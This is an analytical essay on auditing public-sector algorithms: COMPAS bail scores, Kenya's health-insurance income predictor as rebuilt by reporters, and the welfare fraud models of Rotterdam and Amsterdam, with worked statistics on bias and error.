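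Unequal arrest rates could change the conclusions a great deal. In an invented example, 60% of each group reoffend, but police arrest 85% of the Black reoffenders and only 65% of the white ones. The recorded base rates would be 51% and 39%, the same as ProPublica's, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. If the scores were unrelated to which reoffenders were arrested, the true false positive rates would be about 39% and 8%, so ProPublica would have understated the gap. Northpointe's defence would also fail, because 74% of flagged Black defendants would really have reoffended, compared with 90% of flagged white ones.

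Nobody knows the true figures, and if police were more likely to catch white offenders, the distortion would be in the opposite direction. Testers can use the records to measure how well COMPAS predicted arrests in Broward County, but not how well it predicted crime.

### Whether the scores changed decisions

ProPublica's comparison also doesn't show what judges did with the scores. A judge might have detained a defendant with a score of 9 because of the score, or because of a long criminal record that the judge would have read anyway. To measure the tool's effect, a researcher needs to know what the judge would have decided without it.

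The decisions also affect the outcomes. A defendant in jail has little chance of a new arrest, and nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. ProPublica tried to adjust for time in custody, but it could not adjust for bail conditions or closer supervision, either of which could make a new arrest more or less likely.

Two studies have looked for an effect on decisions in Broward County. According to Barenstein, Cowgill found that pretrial decisions changed noticeably at the scores where the label changes, for example between 4 (low) and 5 (medium). Defendants just above and below a cutoff should be nearly alike, so a change there suggests that judges were responding to the label. Cowgill used ProPublica's data, and Barenstein didn't know whether the mistake in it affected the result.

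*Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, examined sentences rather than bail, comparing more than 10,000 court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. It found that defendants with low scores became much less likely to be confined than similar people had been earlier, and those with high scores became much more likely. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened. Other changes, such as new judges or a new policy on jail numbers, could also have affected these results, so the study can't establish how much of the shift came from the score.

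Randomised trials give better evidence, although the published ones test a different tool. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores defendants on age and criminal history and comes with a recommendation on bail. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge would see it. The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the PSA and 75.5% with it. About 25% of defendants in both groups had to post cash bail, and the judge's decisions were no more accurate with the PSA.

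*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in Utah, based on a trial of 9,855 cases in four counties. Judges there released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they didn't see the PSA and 23.6% when they did. Judges who saw the PSA still often overruled it. They set cash bail when the tool recommended release in 46.1% of all cases, compared with 52.7% among judges who didn't see it. Utah judges made these decisions from written files, without a hearing, which may have given the score more influence than it had in Wisconsin.

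Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This is a fair reading, though a shift of five percentage points would still affect about 500 people in a court system that handles 10,000 arrests. They also report that the scores' influence in Virginia faded over time, and that judges there tended to give Black defendants longer sentences when they departed from the recommendation. Judges can therefore treat defendants unequally by race even when the score is accurate for each group.

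Researchers disagree about whether judges improve on the tools when they overrule them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions. In Dane County, by contrast, automatically following the PSA would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. The studies cover different tools and courts, so both results may be correct.

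How much harm the scores did in Broward County depends on how often they changed a decision. If they changed the bail decision for 5% of the 805 Black defendants with false positives, about 40 people were affected. At 30%, about 240 were. Court officials could have measured how often this happened by withholding the score from judges in randomly selected cases, as Dane County did. ProPublica could only obtain records, so it couldn't run that experiment.

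## Kenya's income predictor for health insurance

In 2026, reporters audited Kenya's public health insurance by building a working copy of the government's model, a method called reconstruction. They could run any household through the copy, but they had hardly any real premiums to compare with its results. ProPublica, by contrast, had thousands of real COMPAS scores but couldn't run the formula behind them.

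The model is used to set health insurance contributions for people without a salary. The Social Health Authority (SHA) took over public health insurance from an older fund in October 2024. Salaried workers pay 2.75% of gross pay. Other households pay 2.75% of their income, with a minimum of 300 Kenyan shillings (KSh) a month, or about $2.30. But according to Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026), 83% of the workforce is in the informal economy and has no reliable income records. The authority therefore predicts each household's income from 43 variables, including the sex of the household head and whether the roof is made of tiles or iron sheets.

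### How a proxy means test works

Economists call this a proxy means test. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2024) describes it as a way to estimate a household's economic status from things an official can observe, such as housing and possessions, instead of income or spending records. A World Bank economist helped formalise the method in the 1990s. Governments mostly use it to choose who gets cash or food aid, but Kenya uses it to bill almost every household without a salary.

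The designers need a survey that records both how people live and how much they consume, meaning the value of all the goods and services they use. They prefer consumption to income because people report their spending more accurately than their earnings. A linear regression then finds the set of weights that best predicts consumption from the other answers:

log(predicted consumption per person) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₃x₄₃

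Each x is an answer, for example 1 if the household owns a radio and 0 if it doesn't, and each b is the weight for that answer. The logarithm stops a few very rich households from dominating the result. It also makes each answer change the prediction by a percentage. If the weight for a radio were 0.1, owning one would raise the predicted consumption of any household by about 10.5%. Kenya's model has one set of weights for towns and another for the countryside.

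In *A Poor Means Test?*, Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2016) tested the method on data from nine African countries and found that the standard version helps to filter out people who aren't poor but also excludes many who are. KEMRI-Wellcome also found problems with asking local people to name the poor. It studied an earlier Kenyan subsidy programme that relied on village elders and health volunteers, and found that political interference had left out eligible households and let in ineligible ones.

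### Rebuilding the model

The formula the government published in March 2024 referred to "household-specific and individual-specific indicators" without listing them. In August 2025 Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan newsroom working with Lighthouse Reports and The Guardian, asked the authority for the formula, the variables and the weights. The authority didn't respond until the reporters complained to Kenya's Ombudsman, who ordered it to. In November the authority sent a 10-page document with the formula and the 43 variables, but not the weights.

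The reporters could estimate the weights themselves because the authority had also named its training data, a 2021 government survey of about 17,000 households. According to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, they got the survey from the national statistics bureau, matched the 43 variables to its questions and split the households into urban and rural groups. They fitted a regression to 80% of each group and tested it on the other 20%, comparing the prediction for each household with the consumption recorded in the survey. They therefore used consumption as the ground truth, although the law sets premiums as a share of income.

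The reporters also obtained an unpublished report by IDinsight, a consultancy the authority had hired to evaluate the model. IDinsight finished the report days before the launch in October 2024. It called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households", and found that the survey was out of date and had very little data from the poorest areas. IDinsight proposed a replacement that would first sort households into low, middle and high incomes and then into narrower bands. Fixed rules would correct some of the results, for instance by moving every household whose head wasn't working into the band for KSh 5,000 to 10,000. The reporters built a copy of this version too.

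### Errors by income group

| Households, by recorded consumption | Prediction by the copy of the disclosed model |
|---|---|
| Poorest | 16% correct, 80% too high |
| Poorest 25% | More than half predicted to be above this group |
| Poorest 40%, roughly those below the poverty line | 39% predicted to be above this group |
| Richest | More than 60% too low |

Chance can't explain much of this. The test set had about 3,400 households, so the 39% has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points.

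Africa Uncensored also reported that more than half of poor households were "significantly overcharged". That finding comes from the version of the predictor with IDinsight's changes, but the authority had told the reporters in November 2025 that it was still using the original. According to the methodology, both versions overestimated the earnings of nearly half of low-income households, so "about half" is the safest summary. People Daily's *SHA responds to Africa Uncensored exposé over varying charges and salary deductions* (2026) inflated the results by reporting that 80% to 90% of "the people" were overcharged, when the audit's 80% covers only the poorest households.

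IDinsight had expected its changes to improve predictions for low-income households by 7%. In the reporters' test, the changes reduced the share of households in the correct band from 54% to 47%. The two results could both be right, because IDinsight had collected new survey data, while the reporters tested the changes on households from 2021.

Poor households are more likely to get a prediction that is too high if they have electricity, mostly female members or a head who finished secondary school, because these traits usually go with higher consumption. To show how this happens, the reporters picked out two households that had answered a government survey in 2021 and ran their answers through the copy. One is an elderly farmer in Murang'a County and his wife, who sometimes skip meals. The copy overestimated their income partly because they had a covered toilet and a radio and he had done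 a year of vocational school. The other is a young farmhand in Meru County who lives alone and walks four kilometres to work. Her predicted income was nearly twice the real figure, partly because she had electricity and had finished high school. These results come from the copy, so they don't show what the authority charged either household.

### From questionnaire to premium

Africa Uncensored's worked example is a couple it calls Kamau and Wanjiku, who live in rural Murang'a with two children. It describes them as hypothetical, but a later version of the story in The Elephant says the household comes from the survey. They live on KSh 11,000 a month, and the copy of the predictor puts their income at KSh 18,500.

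The article shows how 16 of their answers change the prediction. Owning their home adds KSh 3,287, a phone adds 2,970, electricity 2,139 and a radio 1,234. A concrete floor subtracts 2,338 and an iron roof 1,710. Together the 16 answers add KSh 7,710. But the article gives KSh 18,500 as both the assumed starting income and the final prediction. That is possible only if the answers it leaves out subtract KSh 7,710, and the starting figure may be a mistake. Because the model predicts the logarithm, each answer changes the result by a percentage, so its value in shillings depends on the other answers.

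The premium itself is easy to calculate:

- On the real income, 2.75% of KSh 11,000 is KSh 303 a month.
- On the predicted income, 2.75% of KSh 18,500 is KSh 509 a month.

The household would pay KSh 206 too much each month, or about KSh 2,500 a year. The article describes this premium as twice what it should be, but it is 1.7 times. The premium is almost the same as the flat KSh 500 that informal workers paid under the old fund, though joining that fund was voluntary.

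The audit found that the model overestimated income for 80% of the poorest households, but they can't all be counted as overcharged. A household owes the minimum premium of KSh 300 on any income up to about KSh 10,900. If a family's income is KSh 5,000 and the model predicts KSh 10,000, the prediction is double the real income but the bill is correct.

The same problem affects the farmer in Murang'a. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model would charge him and his wife more than 2.5 times what it should, although they live far below the poverty line. Kenya's statistics bureau set the rural line at KSh 3,947 a month per adult, or about KSh 7,900 for a couple. Even if a couple had that much and the model predicted 2.5 times as much, their premium would be KSh 543, only 1.8 times the minimum. The 2.5 figure probably compares the farmer and his wife's predicted income with their real income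 and ignores the minimum.

### Why low predictions come out too high

Suppose two families have the same roof, toilet and radio, but one has just lost its harvest. The model predicts the same income for both, somewhere between their real incomes. Many of the poorest people in a survey have recently had bad luck that the questions don't capture, so the model tends to overestimate their incomes. It tends to underestimate the incomes of the richest, because many of them have had good luck that the questions also miss.

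The size of the effect depends on R², the share of the variation in (log) consumption that the model explains. If m is the average log consumption, then for households with a given true consumption

average predicted log ≈ m + R² × (true log − m)

A perfect model has an R² of 1 and predicts the true figure. With an R² of 0, everyone gets the average. The reporters' copy had an R² of 0.66 in towns and 0.46 in the countryside, which gives these typical errors:

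| True consumption | Rural prediction | Urban prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Half the typical level | 45% too high | 27% too high |
| Typical | About right | About right |
| Twice the typical level | 31% too low | 21% too low |

The same model can be right on average for all the households that get a given prediction. Households predicted to have KSh 18,500 may average about that much, even if some have far less and others far more. Both statements can be true, much as ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about COMPAS. The authority's budget depends on the average, but a poor family whose income is overestimated still has to pay the higher bill.

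Better questions would reduce the errors but not eliminate them. The designers could also have lowered every prediction, which would have protected more poor households but raised less money and undercharged the rich even more. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told the reporters that the government chose to assess the wealthy correctly, knowing that this would overcharge more of the poor. He explained that a poor person with a high bill could appeal, but a rich person with a low one would never complain. The formula the authority disclosed is an ordinary regression with no adjustment to favor accuracy for the wealthy. If officials added one later, the copy doesn't include it and probably understates the overcharging.

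### How close the copy is to the real system

The reporters checked their work in three ways. Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown and Delft reviewed it, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). People involved in the system's design gave accounts that fitted the findings. The R² values of the reporters' copy of the system were similar to those in a working paper about a model built on the same survey. At least one author of that paper had helped develop the real system.

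The third check is weaker than it sounds, because two regressions on the same survey will usually have a similar R² even if their weights differ, and they could give a household quite different bills. The paper was probably Ng'ang'a and Khaoya's *Social protection in Kenya* (2025), which used lasso, a kind of regression that shrinks weights and drops variables that add little. According to its abstract, its model missed 25.9% of the poorest 40%, compared with 39% in the reporters' copy. The size of the gap suggests that the choice of method, or the definition of an error, matters a good deal.

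The reporters could have checked their copy more directly by comparing it with real bills. They knew a community health volunteer, whom they call Grace, who helps dozens of people a week fill in the official form. With the consent of 100 of those people, they could have recorded each person's answers and premium, then run the same answers through the copy. If most of the premiums matched, there would be little doubt about the copy. If the real premiums were consistently lower, the authority would have to be using an extra step. The methodology doesn't mention such a test. Reporters who audited welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam didn't need one, because they had the real model files.

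The answers that go into the real system may also differ from those in the survey. People fill in the official form themselves or with help, and some may leave out a fridge to get a lower premium. The authority says it tries to fill in some values automatically from government databases. The formula's age could also distort the bills in either direction. If more poor families have bought phones since 2021, the old weight for a phone will now overestimate their income. But because prices have risen, a formula that predicts income in 2021 shillings will underestimate what people earn in today's shillings.

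### The authority's reply

The authority had not answered the reporters' detailed questions before they published on 4 May 2026, but it replied two days later. According to Nairobi Leo, it defended proxy means testing as an established method also used in countries such as Colombia and Indonesia, and pointed out that the old flat fee took 5% of the income of someone earning KSh 10,000. The point about the flat fee is a fair criticism of the old fund, and the audit didn't compare the model with a flat fee or any other alternative.

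The authority also said in its reply that it groups households into income bands and charges the lowest rate in each band, to protect people from overestimates. The copy lacks this step, which could greatly reduce what Kamau and Wanjiku pay. If their predicted KSh 18,500 fell in a band from 15,000 to 20,000, they would pay KSh 413, and the overcharge would shrink by nearly half. If the band ran from 10,000 to 20,000, they would pay the minimum.

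The authority didn't give the boundaries of its bands, but it published figures on the bills, which Nyambura (2026) reports in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*.

| Monthly premium | Share of assessed informal households |
|---|---|
| KSh 300–500 | 45% |
| KSh 501–850 | 47% |
| KSh 1,001–3,499 | 7.1% |
| Above KSh 3,500 | 0.4% |

Grace told the reporters that most of the people she registers get a premium of KSh 650, which isn't the lowest rate in any of these rows. Either the bands that set the price are narrower than these, or the authority wasn't following its rule when it assessed those people.

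The authority cited the table to argue that the model protects poor households, since 92% of premiums are KSh 850 or less. But the table shows only the size of the bills, and a small bill can still be too high for a household's income. Kamau and Wanjiku's KSh 509 premium would fall in the second row and count in the authority's favour. The table also shows that more than half of these households were billed more than the old flat fee.

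The reporters could test their copy by running every informal household in the survey through it and comparing the spread of premiums with the table. A close match would be decent evidence that the copy works like the real system. If the copy produced many more high premiums than the table shows, that would suggest that the bands or some other adjustment were lowering the real bills.

The authority may have used more than one version of the model. It said in its reply that it had incorporated advice from outside experts, but the document it sent in November 2025 described the plain regression. Health officials had also said earlier that they were refining the tool. The audit therefore gives strong evidence about the model the authority disclosed, but weaker evidence about the bills people received.

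Appeals could correct some of the mistakes, and both Khaoya and the authority cite them in defending the system. But The Star (2025) reported that officials typically didn't consider appeals against premiums below KSh 1,000. If that was still the practice in 2026, at least 92% of assessed households had no real chance of a reduction. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi and struggled to pay while pregnant, told Africa Uncensored that she appealed through the automated line and was turned down without a reason. The authority has promised simpler appeals and faster reviews, but the statement didn't include the number of appeals filed or won.

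### Overcharging and missed treatment

The audit measured errors in predicted income. The reporting also describes people who went without treatment, and Grace said that some were dying at home. Those accounts come from interviews, and more evidence would be needed to link them to the model's errors.

Peris Nduta, who washes clothes for a living in Nairobi, had put off joining the scheme until she broke her leg. The hospital told her to pay a full year's premiums before an operation, which came to KSh 7,800 at KSh 650 a month. Her friends raised less than half of it, and the hospital sent her home. She had the operation a week later, but has since stopped paying her premiums and can't afford aftercare. If she should have been on the minimum premium, her bill would have been KSh 3,600, and it is unclear whether her friends could have covered that. The demand for a year's premiums in advance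 may have delayed her treatment as much as the model did.

Africa Uncensored also writes that KSh 650 can be 10% or more of income for people below the poverty line. That is roughly right for someone living alone at the urban line of KSh 7,193. But the line is per adult and the premium covers a household, so the share would be closer to 3% for a family of four at the line, and higher for families far below it.

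Most informal households don't pay. allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026), a guide by the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, gives official figures for the end of March 2026. The scheme had 12.6 million principal members from the informal sector, but only 4.78 million active contributors from all sectors. Earlier figures from Switch TV suggest that about 890,000 of the contributors were informal workers, which would be around 7% of the registered informal members.

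High premiums could explain some of this, but Nation's *Where's the truth?* cites other reasons: irregular incomes, distrust of government institutions, weak enforcement and people who pay only when they fall ill. It reports that only 22% of registered informal members were active under the old fund, which had no income model. That figure is not directly comparable with the new scheme's roughly 7%, because registration is now compulsory and the total includes many people who would never have joined the old fund.

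To measure the harm from the errors, researchers would need to link each household's real income, assessed premium, payments and hospital visits. The authority holds the premiums and payments and should have the hospital claims. To get incomes, researchers would need a new survey of perhaps a few thousand registered households. They could also use it to measure the real system's errors directly, rather than through a copy of it.

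Researchers could separate the effect of price from the other explanations by comparing households just below and just above the boundary of a band, as Cowgill did with defendants at the COMPAS cutoffs. If noticeably fewer households just above it paid, or went to hospital, the higher premium would be the likely reason. The authority could do this with records it already has, and could let outside researchers use those records with the names removed.

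### Since May 2026

Africa Uncensored and Lighthouse Reports replied that the authority's statement did not refute their findings or address most of their questions (People Daily, *Africa Uncensored demands more answers from SHA After exposé*, 2026). The same month, Ng'ang'a and Khaoya had their working paper withdrawn. The public notice gives no reason.

In July, President William Ruto dropped a separate means test for university funding, saying it "didn't work" because it had nearly closed most universities. Senator Boni Khalwale urged him to reconsider the health scheme too, according to allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026). Ruto's reason concerned the universities' finances, so his decision isn't evidence that the health model misjudges incomes.

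The government has kept the health means test. In a speech on 18 November, Ruto said 33.7 million people had registered and presented the growth in registration as protection from medical bills. When Africa Check asked for the data behind the number, a State House spokesperson said it came from a live dashboard with "limited access".

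## Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam gave reporters the file it had used to calculate real scores. Reporters in Kenya had needed to build a copy of the income model, but those in Rotterdam could alter one fact about a welfare recipient and see how much the actual score changed. Amsterdam later gave the same newsroom access to its own model, which the city had set out to make fair. City staff ran the reporters' tests on data about real applicants.

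### How the reporters got Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and investigates some of them each year to check that the payments are correct. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a risk score to choose roughly 1,000 people a year to investigate. The consultancy Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018.

Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the reporters contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code. The city also sent a list of the model's inputs, evaluations of its performance and a handbook for its data scientists. It released the trained model only when it faced possible court action.

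Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. Reporters found the actual rows of data in the source code of the web file that contained the charts. The city confirmed that this was a mistake and asked them to delete the data. The rows contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes, and after consulting lawyers and privacy experts, Lighthouse Reports decided to keep them until it had published. The data lacked the column recording whether investigators had found anything wrong.

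### What the model predicted

Rotterdam trained the model on 12,707 people it had already investigated. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a WIRED story republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes some of the 315 inputs, including age, sex, the length of the person's last relationship and how often the person had emailed the city. Fifty-four of the inputs came from caseworkers' opinions. For one field, the model recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results".

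The score, from 0 to 1, estimated the chance that a person's benefit broke the rules. Violations included honest mistakes, such as failing to report a small change in income, as well as deliberate fraud, so "fraud model" is a slightly misleading name.

The model combined 500 decision trees to produce the score. Each tree ran up to nine checks on a person's data, with each result determining the next check and the last one leading to a number. The city's software built the trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. The model added up the trees' numbers and converted the total into a score. A tree might check for children if the person was a woman and for language skills if the person was a man, so changing a person's sex in the data could raise one person's score and lower another's.

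The people in the training data were quite different from the people the city scored. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of recipients whom the city investigated at random. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880. Age was by far the most important input, and younger people got higher scores. Scores also fell steadily with age among older people, so the pattern didn't depend only on those 52. But the model had little data for scoring people under 27.

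### Changing one trait for everyone

For each trait, the reporters made copies of the training data that differed only in that trait. For sex, they listed everyone in one copy as a man and everyone in the other as a woman, then ran both copies through the model. This is a true paired test, which the BBC could only approximate because it used photographs of different politicians. The test doesn't need repeating because the model always gives the same score to the same input.

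The test counted a score as high risk if it fell in the top 10% of scores in the original data. When everyone in the data was listed as a woman, 11.3% of people scored above that threshold, compared with 9% when everyone was listed as a man. The model was therefore about 1.25 times as likely to flag a woman as an otherwise identical man.

The reporters also compared the real groups without changing anything, and the two methods sometimes gave very different results.

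| Trait | Real groups compared | Only that trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women's average score 0.01 higher | Almost 0.02 higher |
| Children | Parents 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall | 1.09 times, for one child |
| Dutch language requirement | People who hadn't passed almost twice as likely to be high risk | More than 1.5 times as likely |

Most of the gap for parents came from other traits that parents tend to have, such as a past relationship. For women, other traits hid part of the effect of sex. An auditor who had only a list of scores could have seen the first column but would have had to estimate the second with a statistical model, as ProPublica did for COMPAS.

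The model used about 20 inputs related to language. Language had a larger effect when the reporters changed all of these together: the model was 2.22 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as the same people with good Dutch. The model had no input for ethnicity, but the Dutch human rights institute considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination on the basis of origin.

Some of the altered profiles were implausible, such as a man over 60 with a young child. To reduce this problem, the reporters identified more than 130 rules linking the inputs, for example that a parent must have at least one child, and changed linked inputs together. They also repeated the tests on artificial data and got broadly similar results.

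### From a typical man to a single mother

The WIRED story uses an invented recipient called Sara as an example. It starts with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changes his characteristics step by step. A higher rank on the list means a higher risk, and the city was likely to investigate people ranked above about 27,000.

| Change | Places moved | Position out of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
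| Typical man | | 16,815 |
| Becomes a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Is single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

After the first three changes, Sara is 242 places short of the line. Her money problems push her over it.

The number of places Sara moved can be a misleading measure of how much her score rose, because most scores are bunched in the middle of the list, where a small rise moves a person past thousands of others. The city hadn't released the real list, so the reporters simulated 30,000 scores from a bell curve with the average and spread that the city had given them. On this curve, becoming a woman raises the score by about 0.41 standard deviations and having money problems raises it by about 0.48, so the change that moved Sara the fewest places raised her score the most. If the reporters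 had added the money problems first, each step would have had a different size, though Sara would have ended in the same position.

A real welfare recipient, Pepita Ceelie, also tried the model through a web page the reporters had built. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) describes how her score began at 0.3483, the result for a person with average answers. Having no plan to find work raised it to 0.4174, and 20 years in the same home lowered it to 0.3891. Living outside central Rotterdam raised it above 0.4 again, and being a woman raised it to 0.5123. After she entered her adult son and her divorce, it was 0.643, which the system classed as high risk. The city's algorithm had selected her for investigation in 2021, and the investigators found nothing wrong.

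### How accurate it was

According to the city's evaluation, the model was only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. If that refers to the share of investigations that found a problem, 1,000 random investigations would have found about 210 problems and 1,000 chosen by the model about 315. The other 685 people chosen by the model would have been investigated needlessly. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, looked at the city's accuracy curve and called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description is a little harsh if the 50% figure held up in practice, because finding about 100 more problems a year would be a real gain for the city.

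The reporters could show that the model flagged women and people with poor Dutch more often, but they could not tell whether it wrongly flagged them more often. They needed the results of investigations by group, which the city refused to provide when they asked.

Rotterdam largely accepted the findings. It told the reporters that it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests and had changed the selection of variables four times before suspending the model in 2021. The code contained a test for whether the model flagged some groups too often. The city confirmed that it had never run that test, but said it had run similar ones.

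The city's later description of the model is harder to reconcile with the audit. Rotterdam states that the model didn't process age in *Re-examining benefit recipients*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. The reporters had the 2020–2021 model itself, and age was its most important input. The city also says in the entry that it abandoned an improved version because it couldn't rule out bias linked to people's origin.

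Some accounts overstate what the model and the audit did. Feathers (2023) wrote in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that Rotterdam used the algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people. The city scored that many people, but used the scores only to select about 1,000 a year for investigation. In a later story about Amsterdam, the reporters credited their 2023 investigation with forcing Rotterdam to suspend the system, but Rotterdam had already suspended it in 2021 after criticism from its official auditor.

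### Amsterdam opens its model

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. Smart Check scored new welfare applications, while Rotterdam's model had scored people already on welfare. A caseworker normally reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted the model to take over this screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

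Amsterdam's designers avoided many of Rotterdam's choices. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each input adds to a score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

Amsterdam sent reporters the documents and code as soon as they asked in January 2023. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing data on individual applicants, so the reporters wrote tests, officials ran them on the real data, and the city returned the totals. These showed how many people the model had flagged correctly and wrongly, broken down by eight traits such as sex and citizenship. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this method was the first of its kind.

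Amsterdam gave the reporters the kind of outcome data that Rotterdam had withheld, but they had to trust the officials who did the counting. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. It was more concerned that Amsterdam couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results, and the differences were too large to be rounding errors. The reporters also got results only for the groups they had thought to ask about.

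### The first bias and the attempt to remove it

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, then tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), also published in MIT Technology Review, reports that the model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

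Amsterdam judged fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged about 177 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 137 of every 1,000 Dutch ones, a difference of about 30%. Among only those applicants who did not need investigating, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch (the false positive rate), a much wider gap. As with COMPAS, equalising one measure tends to make another less equal.

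To correct the bias, the data scientists reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data has 600 Western applicants, 40% of whom needed investigating, and 400 non-Western applicants, 60% of whom did. Overall, 48% needed investigating. A standard way to set the weights is to divide the overall share by the group's share:

| | Needed investigating | Didn't need it |
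|---|---|---|
| Western | 48/40 = 1.2 | 52/60 = 0.87 |
| Non-Western | 48/60 = 0.8 | 52/40 = 1.3 |

With these weights, 48% of each group needed investigating, so the training data no longer links nationality to the result. The numbers are invented, but Amsterdam moved its weights in the same directions. Smart Check did not use an applicant's nationality as an input, so reweighting worked indirectly, by weakening what the model learned from inputs that were more common in one group.

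On the data from 2021 and 2022, most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants disappeared. The city hadn't tried to correct the bias against men, and it remained. The reporters also found that the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't looked at, had grown.

### The live pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences for applicants. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The reporters found that the model sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at picking applications that needed investigating.

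The model probably flagged too many people because its cutoff was suited to the training data, in which more than half of the cases had needed investigating. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so that cutoff would be too low in normal use, though raising it would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but the applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, or the reweighting may have corrected too much.

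Chance could also explain part of the 22% difference, because 1,600 applications isn't many. How likely that is depends on the underlying rates. Suppose half the applications came from women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap would be 2.2 percentage points with a margin of error of 3.1, so chance could easily explain it. If it wrongly flagged 30% and 36.6%, the gap would be 6.6 points with a margin of 4.6, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

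The city read the pilot more favourably. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel. The magazine story reports that they did, while Lighthouse's methodology says the model fully replaced them, which made a comparison impossible. If Lighthouse is right, any comparison between the pilot and caseworkers involved different applicants at different times. Having the model and caseworkers assess the same few hundred applications would have given a much firmer answer.

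### Caseworkers and the decision to stop

Before the pilot, Amsterdam took the unusual step of measuring its own caseworkers' bias. They were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The original model had been more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants, but by the pilot it was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants, as the caseworkers were.

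Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. But the team could not rule out that the model was discriminating, and Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

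The decision returned the first check to caseworkers, whose biases the city had just measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

### The case for scoring people

Harry Bodaar, a welfare adviser to Amsterdam and former fraud investigator, wanted to check only the people who needed it. Until 2007 the city had visited every applicant at home, and more than half of its investigations of applications still found nothing wrong. The city argued in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* that a better first check would spare people needless investigations and stop wrong payments before they turned into debts. It had projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

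Rotterdam made a similar argument. It told the reporters that the longer a wrong payment continued, the more unpleasant the outcome for the resident, who might have to repay it.

The Rotterdam figures give this argument some support. If the model found 315 problems in 1,000 investigations, the city would have needed 1,500 random investigations to find as many. The model would then have spared 500 people a year an investigation that found nothing. But the investigations that remained fell more heavily on young people, women and people with poor Dutch. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a political question that no one can settle by examining the model file.

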